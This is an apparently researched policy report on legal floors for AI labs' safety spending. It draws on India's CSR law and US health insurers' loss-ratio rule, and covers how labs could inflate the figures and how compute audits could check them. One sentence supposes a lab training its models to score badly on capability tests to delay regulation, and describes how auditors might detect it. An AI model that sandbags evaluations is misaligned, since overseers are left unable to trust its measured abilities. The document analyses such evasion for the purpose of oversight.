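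AI labs also improve their reputations by doing more safety work than their competitors, so a floor could have the same effect on them. Suppose four labs use equal amounts of compute. One devotes 12 percent of it to safety, the others devote 4 percent each, and a law sets a floor of 6 percent. If all four move to 6 percent, the total compute used for safety doesn't change, and the lab that was doing the most safety work cuts it in half.

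The level of the floor therefore matters for high spenders as well as low ones. AI Futures Project's starting level of around 5 percent is slightly below Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research compute that goes to safety, so Anthropic could cut back and still comply. A floor of 25 percent would probably be above what any lab does now, so at first no lab could cut back and still comply. Whoever chooses the percentage for Becker's proposed California bill will face this problem. A law could also forbid labs to reduce their existing share, but a lab that expected such a law would have a reason to keep its share low until the law passed.

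Companies also appear to have paid for some of their social spending by giving up advertising. The share that advertised fell among companies covered by the law relative to other companies, although the result was not statistically significant among smaller companies. Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that social spending, like advertising, benefits an Indian company mainly by creating goodwill. A lab with a quota to fill might similarly favour safety projects that make good publicity over those that could produce embarrassing results.

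The law cost companies more than the 2 percent. When the government's plan for a strict requirement became public in August 2010, the share prices of companies just above the profit threshold fell by about 3 percent relative to those just below it. Dharmapala and Khanna attribute part of the fall to the cost of committees, consultants and disclosure. Another study, *Who Benefits from Mandatory CSR?*, found that the law hurt industrial firms and firms with high capital spending, and concluded that a single rule for all companies was a mistake. Neither study measured whether schools, health or the environment in India improved.

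### The 80 percent rule for health insurers

American health insurers have had to meet a national minimum since 2011, under the Affordable Care Act. The law uses a figure called the medical loss ratio. Clark (2025), an examiner at California's health plan regulator, gives the formula in *2024 Federal Medical Loss Ratio (MLR) Summary*:

(medical claims + quality improvement) / (premiums − taxes and regulatory fees).

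The ratio must be at least 80 percent for policies sold to individuals and small employers, and 85 percent for those sold to large employers. An insurer that falls short has to refund the difference to its customers. For example, if an insurer subject to the 80 percent minimum collects $100 in premiums, after taxes and fees, and spends $79 on claims and quality improvement, it owes its customers $1.

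Claims are mostly bills from doctors and hospitals, so an auditor can check them against outside records. Quality improvement is closer to AI safety work because it is a protective activity that the company organises itself, often with the same staff and computers it uses for ordinary business.

### The definition of quality improvement

Under the regulation, in eCFR's *Activities that improve health care quality*, an insurer can count an activity only if it meets four conditions. The activity must:

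- aim to improve the quality of health care
- make good health outcomes more likely, in ways that people can measure objectively and verify
- benefit particular patients or groups of patients, with any benefit to outsiders adding no cost
- rest on evidence-based medicine, accepted clinical practice, or the criteria of recognised professional or official bodies

It must also be "primarily designed" for at least one of five purposes: improving health outcomes, preventing hospital readmissions, making care safer, promoting wellness, or making better use of health data. The regulation gives examples for most of these and lists 14 exclusions. Many of the distinctions have a rough equivalent at an AI lab.

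| Insurer's activity | Treatment | Similar activity at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Checking prescriptions in advance for dangerous drug interactions | Counts | Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release |
| Hotline staffed by health professionals | Only the part that improves quality counts | Security work that protects both model weights and customer data |
| Programmes meant mainly to control costs | Excluded | Making a model cheaper to run |
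| Systems for processing claims | Excluded | Systems for serving customers |
| Fraud prevention | Excluded | Blocking stolen payment cards |
| Marketing | Excluded | Advertising a model as safe |
| Quality work paid for by a grant | Excluded | Safety research paid for by a foundation |

The last exclusion covers anything the regulation does not expressly include. An insurer can ask the health secretary to approve a new activity, but must show that the cost serves the law's purpose. The same approach would suit a safety law. It keeps the certainty of a closed list and lets labs add research that nobody had thought of when the law passed, as long as they make their case before counting the cost.

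Regulators also capped one mixed expense. When the United States adopted a new set of medical codes, ICD-10, they let insurers count part of the cost as quality improvement, but only up to 0.3 percent of premiums. A safety law could cap mixed activity in the same way. If Larsen and Dean's example lab could count mixed work up to 1 percent of its compute, its safety share would rise from 4 to at most 5 percent, however much product work it tried to include. That cap is far stricter than the US tax rule for dual-purpose software, which would let the lab count a quarter of its mixed research.

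The requirement for accepted medical evidence is much harder to copy for AI safety. Medicine has clinical trials and long-established professional bodies, but AI safety has few accepted standards, and some of its most useful research involves looking for dangers that nobody can yet measure. An equivalent rule would favour established tests over interpretability and other exploratory work.

### Tightening the definition

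Insurers could still argue about what counted. The consultancy Milliman wrote in *Pandemic induced medical loss ratio opportunities* (2021) that many health companies were undertaking some kind of "digital transformation" and that many of these strategies could qualify as quality improvement. That may be correct, since insurers can count information technology needed for qualifying activities. But the same project may also reduce the insurer's ordinary operating costs.

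Overheads caused more trouble. Some insurers counted only direct costs, such as the salaries of staff who did quality work. Others added part of their spending on offices, marketing, head office overheads and the large computers they used mainly to process claims, according to the *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2023 Final Rule* (2022) from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that administers the spending rule. Some also included their contractors' profits. In 2022, more than eleven years after the government first issued the definition, CMS responded by limiting the category to expenses "directly related" to improving quality.

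CMS later made a similar change for private plans in Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. Myers and Stauffer's *Prohibited Costs in QIA* reports that unclear rules had led insurers to include widely different costs and had put some at a disadvantage. A safety law should let labs count only direct costs from the start, because otherwise a lab that reported honestly would look worse than one that counted part of its head office costs as safety spending.

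For a time, insurers didn't have to show that they had spent anything on quality. Between 2011 and 2015 they had reported spending an average of 0.8 percent of premiums on it, and a rule for 2019 let any insurer claim that percentage without tracking its actual spending. Several cities sued, arguing that this in effect lowered the minimum from 80 to 79.2 percent. In March 2021 the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (2021) agreed that the change was unlawful, because the statute requires insurers to report what a plan "expends", meaning the amount it actually pays out. According to Columbus City Attorney's *Federal Court Rules Trump Admin Undermined ACA*, the court objected that insurers could take credit for quality spending "without actually proving that they have done so".

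The law should state that only a lab's actual use counts. A standard rate would appeal to AI labs too, since it would save them from sorting through thousands of training runs. But if every lab could claim the industry average, one that did 1 percent might receive credit for 6 percent.

### How insurers reached the minimum

*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) examined insurers' accounts from 2005 to 2013. It compared insurers whose ratios had been low in the five years before the law with those that already met the minimum. If the two groups' spending diverged suddenly in 2011, the rule was probably responsible.

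Insurers that had been below the minimum raised the share of premiums they spent on claims by about as much as they needed to. In the market for individual policies, their spending on claims rose by 7 percent relative to other insurers. That was just enough to bring into compliance an insurer that had been spending $75 of every $100 in premiums on claims. In the market for employers' policies, the increase was about 2 percent, but that estimate is imprecise. Premiums hardly changed, although the law was partly meant to lower them.

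The rule gave these insurers little reason to control costs. An insurer that collects $100 in premiums and keeps claims down to $79 has to pay for the negotiations and checks that make this possible, and then give the $1 it saved to its customers. If it lets claims rise to $80, it owes nothing and keeps the same $20. The rule also limits the insurer's margin as a share of premiums, not in dollars, so the insurer could keep $22 if claims rose to $88 and premiums to $110.

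Relabelling does not explain the result, because administrative costs fell by far less than claims rose, if they fell at all. The study is also limited because Cicala and colleagues had to guess from past ratios which insurers the rule would affect, and they could measure only the difference between two groups of insurers, not the effect on the whole industry.

It's also unclear whether patients gained. Insurers may have paid higher prices for the same treatment, or they may have covered more care and left patients with smaller bills. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase had probably reduced what patients paid out of pocket. CMS has cited the rebates and higher ratios as evidence that the rule works, but the ratio rises by the same amount whether insurers buy better care or pay more for the same care. A regulator who cited a rising share of spending on safety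 as proof of success would make the same mistake.

Unlike in India, the minimum does not seem to have led those already above it to cut back. Cicala and colleagues found very little change among such insurers. Zhao reports that the average ratio for individual policies rose from 84.1 percent in 2011 to 92.9 percent in 2016, well above the required 80. Other parts of the Affordable Care Act transformed that market in 2014, so the minimum may have had little to do with the later increase.

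### Applying a floor to AI labs

The two countries probably differed because an insurer can't easily cut its spending on treatment that its policies cover, while an Indian company could cancel a donation at any time. A lab's monitoring of its own AI agents is more like a medical claim, because the cost depends on how much the agents do. Safety research is more like the donation, since a lab can stop an interpretability project without any customer noticing. A minimum for safety research is therefore at greater risk of becoming a maximum than the insurance rule was.

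The definition would also matter far more for a lab than for an insurer. The American rule has survived a loose definition of quality improvement partly because that spending made up only about 0.8 percent of premiums. An insurer that overstated it by half would raise its ratio by just 0.4 percentage points. At a lab, the entire qualifying total would be work that is hard to define. If Anthropic had overstated its safety work by half, its true share of research compute would be 4 percent instead of 6.

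Like insurers, labs would have only a weak incentive to be efficient. Suppose a lab must use 25 of its 100 units of compute for safety, and an engineer finds a way to run all its safety experiments with half as much. The lab must still use 25 units, so it now needs another 12.5 units of safety work. That is a good result if useful projects are waiting, but otherwise the easiest response is to keep running the experiments inefficiently. A minimum share also wouldn't limit the amount of capability research, since a lab that quadrupled its safety compute could quadruple everything else too.

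India's three-year average would be a particularly bad model. Averaging makes sense for a company whose profits go up and down, but a lab's compute can grow several times over in a year. Suppose a lab used 1, 4 and 16 units of compute in the last three years and uses 64 this year. A quarter of the three-year average is 1.75 units, which is less than 3 percent of this year's compute. The calculation should use compute from the current year, over a period long enough to include both busy and quiet weeks.

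Labs would also need time to meet a minimum. Indian companies that had trouble finding good causes could choose among schools, clinics and charities that already existed. A lab that had to raise its safety share from 6 to 25 percent in a year would need many more safety researchers and projects than it has, and might fill the gap with large, repetitive experiments. Raising the minimum in steps would give it time to hire people. Letting the lab explain a shortfall, as India does, could also help if the lab had to name the projects it had tried to start and a regulator could reject a poor excuse.

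## How could a lab inflate its safety figure?

A lab that can't find enough good safety projects to meet a spending minimum can close the gap by counting other spending as safety work. For example, a hypothetical lab spends $10 billion a year on AI and devotes 5 percent of that to real safety work, but a new law requires 15 percent.

| Spending, in millions of dollars | Compute | Staff | Outside services | Total |
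|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work | 300 | 150 | 50 | 500 |
| Capability research | 3,500 | 600 | 100 | 4,200 |
| General post-training and reliability | 1,200 | 400 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Serving customers | 2,400 | 350 | 150 | 2,900 |
| Idle chips | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Total | 8,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

To comply honestly, the lab can either move $1 billion from other work to safety or keep its other work and add about $1.18 billion in safety spending. The second amount is larger because new spending also raises the total.

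### Relabelling

If the lab calls $1 billion of its general post-training and reliability work "alignment", it raises its safety share from 5 to 15 percent without changing anyone's job. The lab wouldn't have to lie, since such work does prevent some accidents.

The best protection is to count nothing until the lab has identified the part of a project that reduces severe harm and shown what that part cost. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, take a similarly suspicious approach to a cap on capability research. They want a definition that still works when companies reframe their activities to escape it, and they would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss capability work. They note that the simplest robust definition would treat everything an AI company does as capability work. They make exceptions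 for narrow safety work and narrow product development, but would consider dropping either exception if it proved too hard to judge. A spending floor can't drop the category of safety work, because there would then be nothing to count.

A regulator would also notice if reported spending on post-training fell by as much as safety spending rose. The same pattern exposed relabelling among Chinese manufacturers. But this check fails when a growing lab books a new post-training programme as safety work from its first day, because no other category falls.

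### Shared costs

Suppose the lab runs a testing platform that costs $300 million a year. Safety teams use a third of its chip-hours, so $100 million is already counted as safety spending. The lab could argue that the whole platform exists to test models and count its full cost as safety spending, which would raise the share to 7 percent.

Requiring labs to count only direct costs, as American health insurers now must for their quality work, would exclude head office costs but not the costs of a shared platform. The law also needs a rule for splitting those shared costs. It could require labs to divide them by measured use, applying the same method to every team and choosing it before the year begins.

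The measure used to split the platform's cost still affects the figure. If safety teams run 80 percent of the jobs but most of those jobs are short, splitting the cost by number of jobs assigns them $240 million instead of $100 million, and the lab reports 6.4 percent. Chip-hours are harder to manipulate than jobs, because a lab can cut one job into ten without using any more compute.

### Internal prices

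When a lab owns its chips, no invoice shows what an hour of computing costs. Suppose the true cost is $2, including electricity and wear. The safety teams' 150 million chip-hours cost the $300 million in the table. If the lab charges those teams $6 an hour instead, their compute costs $900 million on paper. Charging everyone else about $1.84 keeps the total at $8 billion, and the safety share rises to 11 percent.

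The remedy is to charge every team the same average cost, taken from the audited accounts. A law could also avoid prices by counting chip-hours, but then the lab could exploit the differences between chips. Suppose an old chip does a quarter of the work of a new one. If the lab gives its safety researchers four old chips for each new one they hand over, the researchers have the same computing power as before, but their share of the lab's chip-hours rises from just under 4 percent to 15 percent.

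Larsen and Dean propose that labs convert all chip-hours to a common unit, such as the equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and publish the conversion ratios. That removes most of the problem, but the ratio between two chips depends on the task, so a lab could still choose a task that inflates its safety figure.

### Moving capability work out of the total

The lab can also leave its safety spending alone and shrink the total it is measured against. This is hard if the law counts all AI spending, because the lab would have to leave out two thirds of its budget, cutting the total to $3.3 billion, for its $500 million of safety spending to reach 15 percent. It is easier if the law counts only research and development. That excludes spending on serving customers and on idle chips, so the lab's total is $6.5 billion and its true safety share is 7.7 percent. The lab could report 10 percent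 by calling $1.5 billion of capability research "product development" and leaving it out of the total.

If the total includes all of the lab's AI spending, labeling capability research as product work doesn't raise the safety share, so the lab would have to move the research out of the company. Paying a partner to do it works if the law counts the lab's own chip-hours, but not if it counts dollars, because the payment still counts as spending on outside services. The lab could avoid both measures through an exchange in which, for example, the partner trains part of a model on its own chips and gets free use of the result. Moving $1.5 billion of capability research out this way would raise the safety share of all the lab's spending only from 5 to 5.9 percent. The same arrangement would do far more damage under a cap on capability research, because nothing would limit the work done outside.

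AI Futures Project describes two ways a lab could do capability work with compute that appears to serve another purpose. An outside company could generate training data or have models attempt practice tasks, then send the lab the filtered or graded results. Or the lab could serve customers as usual and train on their conversations. Its best guess is that labs should agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data. A complete ban would also stop a lab from using attempted misuse to improve its filters, so drafters might want an exception for data that only trains safeguards.

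Larsen and Dean would allow compute that serves customers and also produces training data, but would count it toward capability research. In their example, it makes up 2 percent of a lab's compute, which they add to the 64 percent for capability research to get 66. They single out outside compute and misclassified capability work as two loopholes that labs could use without explicit deception. A manager who buys a useful data set or labels a project generously may not think of it as cheating. Larsen and Dean therefore want each report to state explicitly that the lab uses neither loophole.

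Even this would miss capability that a lab gets from work already done. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines laws that apply once a model's training has used a certain amount of compute. The loopholes it identifies are fine-tuning an existing model, reusing one to train another, expanding one, and using more compute when the model answers. Distillation is a form of reuse in which a new model learns from the outputs of an older one. If the older model belongs to someone else, most of the compute behind the new model's abilities never appears in the lab's account.

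### The FRONTIER Act's measure of spending

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte dated 22 July, defines AI development spending in a way that drafters could adapt. The bill uses the definition to decide which companies it covers, not to set a safety share. Its two thresholds apply to developers of frontier models and are recalculated each month over the previous 36 months, with affiliates included.

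| Category | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The spending measure covers amounts "paid or incurred" for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company treats them in its accounts or tax returns. A company therefore can't make itself look smaller by spreading the cost of a purchase over several years. If the invented lab buys $6 billion of chips that will last five years, its accounts show a cost of $1.2 billion a year, but the bill counts the full $6 billion at once.

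That is sensible for deciding which companies are large, but it would work badly for a yearly floor. In the year of the purchase, the lab's total would jump from $10 billion to $14.8 billion, and its required safety spending would rise to $2.2 billion. In each of the next four years, the total would be $8.8 billion and the requirement $1.3 billion, even though the lab was using the same chips in all five years. A floor should count the compute a lab uses during the year, regardless of when it bought the chips.

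The phrase "paid or incurred" would also need to be more precise. If outside testers finish a $100 million project in December and the lab pays them in January, the lab incurs the cost in one year and pays it in the next. The difference hardly matters over 36 months, but a lab with a yearly quota could count the cost in whichever year suited it, or try to count it in both.

Counting security and evaluation in the same total as training prevents a lab from reducing the total by relabeling one as another. But the list doesn't mention serving customers, so a lab might still reduce the total by labeling work as product work. The definition counts only costs "attributable" to the listed activities, and it doesn't explain how to split a cost that is only partly attributable.

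Read literally, the bill's definition of an affiliate may not cover a subsidiary that a lab owns directly, because it refers to companies that control one another "through an intermediary". A court might well read it more sensibly, but a safety law should refer to both direct and indirect control. Even that wording would not cover an independent partner.

The bill does better on training compute, because it counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications as well as for the original training run. This closes the first loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos list. Distillation is less clearly covered, because training a new model on an old one's outputs doesn't modify the old one.

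### Choosing the right moment

Suppose the law measures spending only in the last quarter of each year. The lab spends $2.5 billion a quarter, including $125 million on safety, of which $75 million is compute. It could postpone all its safety experiments until the fourth quarter and move capability experiments earlier, keeping total spending the same each quarter. Safety spending in the last quarter would then be $350 million, or 14 percent, while the share for the whole year would still be 5 percent.

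Measuring all year removes the advantage. Larsen and Dean suggest a report every two weeks, covering the previous two weeks. Figures for such short periods are too erratic to hold each one to a floor, but a law could require frequent reports and apply the floor to the year as a whole.

Multi-year grants create a similar problem. If the lab promises $500 million to universities over five years and counts it all in the first year, it reports 9.5 percent. If it can count only the $100 million that the universities spend that year, it reports 5.9 percent.

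A yearly total leaves out work a lab did before the law took effect. AI Futures Project warns that a lab facing a pause could generate training data in advance and use it later. The law could require labs to declare large stocks of such data at the start, but it would be hard to estimate how much capability work a given stock represented.

Some rules would take effect, or become stricter, only when models reached a certain capability, as in ptd's proposal for 25 percent once models reach 205 points on Epoch's index. A lab could delay these rules by training its models to do badly on the test. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on the relevant tasks to see whether its score jumps, and by having AI systems search the lab's research for signs of such training.

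### Payments to related organisations

AI Futures Project would let labs meet part of a floor by donating compute to outside safety non-profits. This supports independent research, but it also lets labs pay organisations they control. Suppose the invented lab gives $400 million to an institute it founded. The institute spends $50 million on research and pays the other $350 million back to the lab for access to its models, which costs the lab almost nothing to provide. The lab reports 8.7 percent, although it has paid for only $50 million of extra safety work.

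A law should count only the part of a lab's donation that the recipient spends on qualifying work, and deduct anything that returns to the lab. It could also exclude recipients with financial ties to the lab. The FRONTIER Act forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and the same test would be suitable for recipients.

An institute that gets nearly all its income from one lab has reason to avoid subjects that would embarrass the lab, even if the lab owns no part of it and has no seat on its board. The lab's money may also pay for work that would have happened anyway, as with energy certificates.

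### Cheap tests and paperwork

The lab's idle chips cost $600 million a year. Larsen and Dean list three kinds of idle compute: spares that must be ready if other chips fail, chips that are down, and new racks not yet in use. The lab could run old safety tests on half of these chips and stop whenever it needed the chips for something else. The extra cost would be mostly electricity, but the lab could report another $300 million of safety compute, raising its safety share to 8 percent.

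A law could count a run only if the lab had written down beforehand what it wanted to learn and which decision the answer might change. That would exclude a test whose result the lab already knew. But a determined lab can always change a test slightly and ask a new question about it. Larsen and Dean would make labs publish descriptions of around 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each project used. If half of a lab's safety compute went to repeated tests, about 15 of the 30 descriptions would look very similar.

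Counting compliance work raises the figure by less. If the lab counts $60 million spent on lawyers, filings and auditors, it reports 5.6 percent. The FRONTIER Act would add to this work by requiring large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year and pay for an annual independent audit. Even if the law excludes paperwork, a lab could ask its safety researchers to write the filings, since their salaries already count.

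### Six modest adjustments

Modest versions of six of these methods are enough to take the invented lab past the floor.

| Adjustment | Reported safety spending | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | 5.0% |
| Relabel a sixth of post-training and reliability work | $800 million | 8.0% |
| Split the testing platform by number of jobs | $940 million | 9.4% |
| Charge safety researchers $3 per chip-hour, not $2 | $1,090 million | 10.9% |
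| Run old tests on half of the idle chips | $1,390 million | 13.9% |
| Count compliance paperwork | $1,450 million | 14.5% |
| Have a partner do $400 million of capability research on its own chips | $1,450 million | 15.1% |

An accountant could defend each adjustment separately, and an auditor who considered them one at a time might accept them all. A law therefore has to set the accounting rules in advance as well as forbid false statements. The most important rules are how to split shared costs, what to charge for a chip-hour and what to include in the total.

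### When relabelling pays

A lab that cares only about money will relabel if

S > p × F,

where S is what it saves by not doing the real safety work, p is the probability that it gets caught and punished, and F is the penalty. The cost of relabelling itself is small enough to ignore.

The invented lab is $1 billion short. If real safety work would bring it $200 million in other benefits, such as a better product or reputation, S is $800 million. If the chance of punishment is 10 percent, the penalty has to be above $8 billion to deter the lab. The penalty can be smaller if a lab that gets caught also has to do the missing work, because then it saves nothing.

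| Chance of punishment | Penalty needed | Penalty needed if the lab must also do the missing work |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $16 billion | $15.2 billion |
| 10% | $8 billion | $7.2 billion |
| 25% | $3.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 50% | $1.6 billion | $800 million |
| 80% | $1 billion | $200 million |

Existing penalties are far below these amounts. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so even if the lab were certain to be fined for a single violation, it would lose only about 0.1% of what it saved. Larsen and Dean suggest that labs first publish their compute figures under SB 53, then move them as soon as possible to documents that carry real liability, such as their financial disclosures.

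The savings could be much larger than $800 million if chips are scarce, because a lab might have to take extra safety compute from paying customers. In Gan's model, taking it only from customers, and none from capability research, came within one percentage point of the best tested rule at reducing the probability of catastrophe. But Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 imply almost $7 of revenue for every dollar of compute spent on paying customers. The last billion dollars of compute surely earns less than that average, but a lab that had to take it from customers could still lose several billion dollars in sales.

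A clearer definition can deter a lab more than a larger fine can. Suppose auditors notice half of all relabelling, but in four cases out of five the lab persuades a court that its reading of the law was reasonable. The chance of punishment is then 10 percent, and deterring the lab takes the $8 billion penalty. If a clearer definition lets the regulator win every case, the chance rises to 50 percent and $1.6 billion is enough. The explicit statements that Larsen and Dean want from labs would help in the same way, because a lab that relabelled work would be making a false claim instead of a debatable one. Larsen and Dean also expect executives and directors to check the figures more carefully if signing false ones could count as lying.

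Employees, as well as outside inspectors, could detect relabelling, since relabelling $1 billion of work involves many people who know what they were doing before. AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might be enough to verify how much compute goes to customers, if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties. These measures would probably work less well for safety research, because an employee can easily tell whether a chip was serving customers but may honestly believe that post-training is safety work.

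### What a strict rule discourages

Closing every loophole would also reduce some useful research. Suppose that $200 million of the invented lab's genuine safety work also makes its models more capable, and a strict law disqualifies all of it. The lab's share falls from 5 percent to 3 percent, and the additional qualifying work it needs rises from $1 billion to $1.2 billion. The lab could then cancel the mixed research and spend the $200 million on projects with no commercial use. Its reported share would return to 5 percent even if the new projects did less to prevent harm.

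Researchers would also have a reason not to look for side effects, which would leave the lab knowing less about its own models. A team that finds a way to make a programming agent more honest might avoid measuring whether the agent also writes better code, because if it does, the project could lose its status as safety work.

A strict rule might also lead a lab to separate its safety staff from the people who build its models. Researchers who work inside a training team are hard to account for, because they share meetings, code and chips with everyone else. Moving them to a separate department with its own budget would make the records much cleaner, but they might then learn about a dangerous change in a model only after the training run had finished. Anthropic threw away three days of training when it found reward hacking in February 2026, and a lab whose safety team saw only finished models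 might have to throw away weeks.

A law can reduce these problems by letting staff inside training teams count part of their time, and by giving mixed projects their own line in the report. The lab would get credit for the part it could show was safety work and would have no reason to hide the rest. The split doesn't have to be exact. If 60 researchers who cost $500,000 a year each spend half their time on safety, and the lab claims 60 percent, it overstates its safety spending by $3 million, or 0.03 percent of its total spending.

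A rule that requires labs to publish their safety research needs exceptions too. AI Futures Project proposes approving some in advance, such as for code that reveals a model's design, and letting researchers ask the auditors for others case by case. As part of a plan to limit which models can do AI research, it also considers a much stricter rule that would ban safety research on any compute outside the published allocation. This would prevent labs from disguising capability research on that compute as safety work. It would also stop a lab from doing more safety research than it was willing to publish.

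## What records and audits would make the figure checkable?

An auditor can enforce accounting rules only if the lab keeps the right records while it does the work. The most detailed proposal for such records is the verified compute allocation disclosure, or VCAD, a regular report of how a lab used its chips, checked by an outside auditor. Larsen and Dean designed their version to police a cap on capability research, but most of it would also work for checking a safety share. They published it quickly and said in their announcement that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

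### From a job on a chip to a published share

The lab first builds a database of every job its chips run. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. The other details depend on the kind of job.

| Kind of job | Who answers for it | What else the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and data sets, links to any jobs or AI agents it started, and to the agent that started it |
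| Serving customers | The customer's account | Model, amount of text, transcript if the lab keeps one, whether the data feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | An internal account | The same, plus links to any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, amount of text, transcript if the lab keeps one, link to the jobs it watches |

The links matter because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. If an agent on a safety project launches a run that trains a better programming model, an auditor can trace that run back to the project. The log is less informative for customers whose contracts forbid the lab to keep their data, because an auditor can see how much compute they used but not what they used it for.

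Next, the lab converts all chip-hours to one unit, so that an hour on a slow chip counts for less than an hour on a fast one. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, using the strict definition that counts any gain in capability. Finally, the lab estimates how much compute was idle. A lab with 100,000 identical chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If its logs account for 31.2 million, it reports the other 2.4 million, or 7 percent, as idle. A training run that someone kept out of the logs would also be counted in that 7 percent, so an auditor should check the idle figure against the electricity bills, because busy chips draw far more power than idle ones.

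The first column below shows the figures that Larsen and Dean's example lab would publish. The second shows the same lab's figures after it has moved compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
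| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The report would also describe the method, list the discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, give an estimated error rate, and include the random sample of about 30 project descriptions.

A safety law would need a separate category for safety research. "Other research" is any research that does little for capability, which could include a study of how students use chatbots, and safety research that also improves a model is counted in the 64 percent. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) separates safety research from other AI research, which is closer to what a spending floor requires.

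### Two things to verify

According to Lifland, an auditor has to confirm both that the lab used the compute in its records as it claims and that it has no other compute. To check how the recorded compute was used, the auditor can read a job's code, look at its data and question the job's owner. To check for unrecorded compute, the auditor has to count chips, using purchase records, cloud contracts and visits to data centres.

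The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors can verify now or soon, partly because only a few companies have much of it. But an inspector who verifies that a chip was used for research still has to find out what the research was for, which is harder.

Engineers are working on methods that would rely less on the lab's honesty. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices on the data centre's network record what passes between machines. The operator commits to its records in advance, and inspectors then choose some at random and examine them on computers with no outside connection. The operator can't alter the chosen records without being detected, because the altered records would no longer match the commitment.

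*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that these tools aren't ready to use. It covers treaties between countries that expect each other to cheat. A national regulator can rely on weaker verification because it can question employees under oath and prosecute a company that lies.

### What a 6 percent error would mean

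Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method would withstand a lab determined to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. They don't specify what the 6 percent is a percentage of in the sentence summarising this claim, and the choice of base matters greatly when the category is small.

| Possible meaning | Error, in points of all compute | Least that could be genuine in a reported 4% |
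|---|---|---|
| 6 points of all compute | 6 | 0% |
| 6% of capability research | 3.8 | 0.2% |
| 6% of the category itself | 0.2 | 3.8% |

The first meaning fits their purpose best, because under a cap the main question is how much capability work a lab could hide. A lab that reported 20 percent might really be using 26 percent, but that is still far below the 66 percent it started with, so the audit would confirm a large slowdown. It couldn't show, however, whether a lab that reported 4 percent for other research had done any. Under a floor of 25 percent, a lab that really used only 19 percent could pass.

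Under the second meaning, small categories are hard to audit even if nobody cheats. If the people and AI systems sorting the jobs mistook only 6 percent of capability research for other research, the reported category would grow from its true 4 percent to 7.8 percent, and almost half of it would be misclassified. A disclosure law should therefore require an error estimate for the safety figure itself, because that figure could have a very high error rate even if the rate for the whole report is low.

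### How sure an auditor has to be

Auditors offer two standard levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they mainly question staff and look for inconsistent figures, then state that they found nothing to suggest the report is wrong. For reasonable assurance, they also test the underlying records and the system that produced them, then give an opinion that the report is fairly stated. Reasonable assurance costs more, and it still doesn't guarantee that the report is correct.

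Both kinds need a rule to check the figure against. An auditor can confirm that a job used 12,000 chip-hours, but can't confirm that it was safety work if the law doesn't define safety work. A new law could require two opinions, with reasonable assurance for the total compute and limited assurance for the classification until auditors have more experience with it. A single opinion on the whole report might lead readers to believe that the auditor had tested the classification, which is harder to check, as thoroughly as the total.

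Auditors also set a materiality threshold, which is the size of error that could change a reader's decision. They don't insist on correcting errors that total less than this. For ordinary company accounts, a common starting point is 5 percent of profit before tax. A safety figure needs its own threshold. The invented lab spends $10 billion a year, including $500 million on safety. A threshold of 5 percent of total spending would be $500 million, so the entire safety budget could be fictitious without affecting the auditor's opinion. A threshold of 5 percent of the safety budget would be $25 million. Even that is too much if the lab is close to a legal minimum. If the minimum were 15 percent of total spending, a lab with the same total spending that reported 15.1 percent would pass by only $10 million.

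Nobody can examine every job, so auditors take samples. Larsen and Dean would choose projects in proportion to their compute, so one that used ten times as much would be ten times as likely to come up. If a fraction f of the compute in a category is mislabelled, the chance that n random draws all miss it is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

| Mislabelled share of the category | Chance that 30 draws all miss it |
|---|---|
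| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 20% | 0.1% |

Thirty descriptions are therefore enough to expose a lab that fills its safety category with product work, provided readers can recognise that work. If only a small amount were mislabelled, a sample of thirty would often contain none of it. If 1 percent of the compute were mislabelled, an auditor would need 299 draws for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one example. A report of thirty descriptions every two weeks would provide 780 draws a year, though the largest projects would be drawn repeatedly.

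A lab that writes its project descriptions after the auditor has drawn the sample can make almost anything sound like safety research. The lab should write each description when the project starts, and the auditor should compare the sampled descriptions with the code and with messages the team sent during the project.

### Money, staff time and compute

Job logs cover only compute. A law that also counts money or staff time needs other records, which vary in quality as evidence.

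| Unit | Lab's own record | Evidence from elsewhere | Hardest thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Accounts for each project | Suppliers' invoices, payroll, bank payments | How the lab splits shared costs |
| Staff time | Weekly time records | Payroll, calendars, dated changes to code | What a given hour was for |
| Compute | Automatic job logs | Chip purchases, cloud bills, electricity use | What a job was for |

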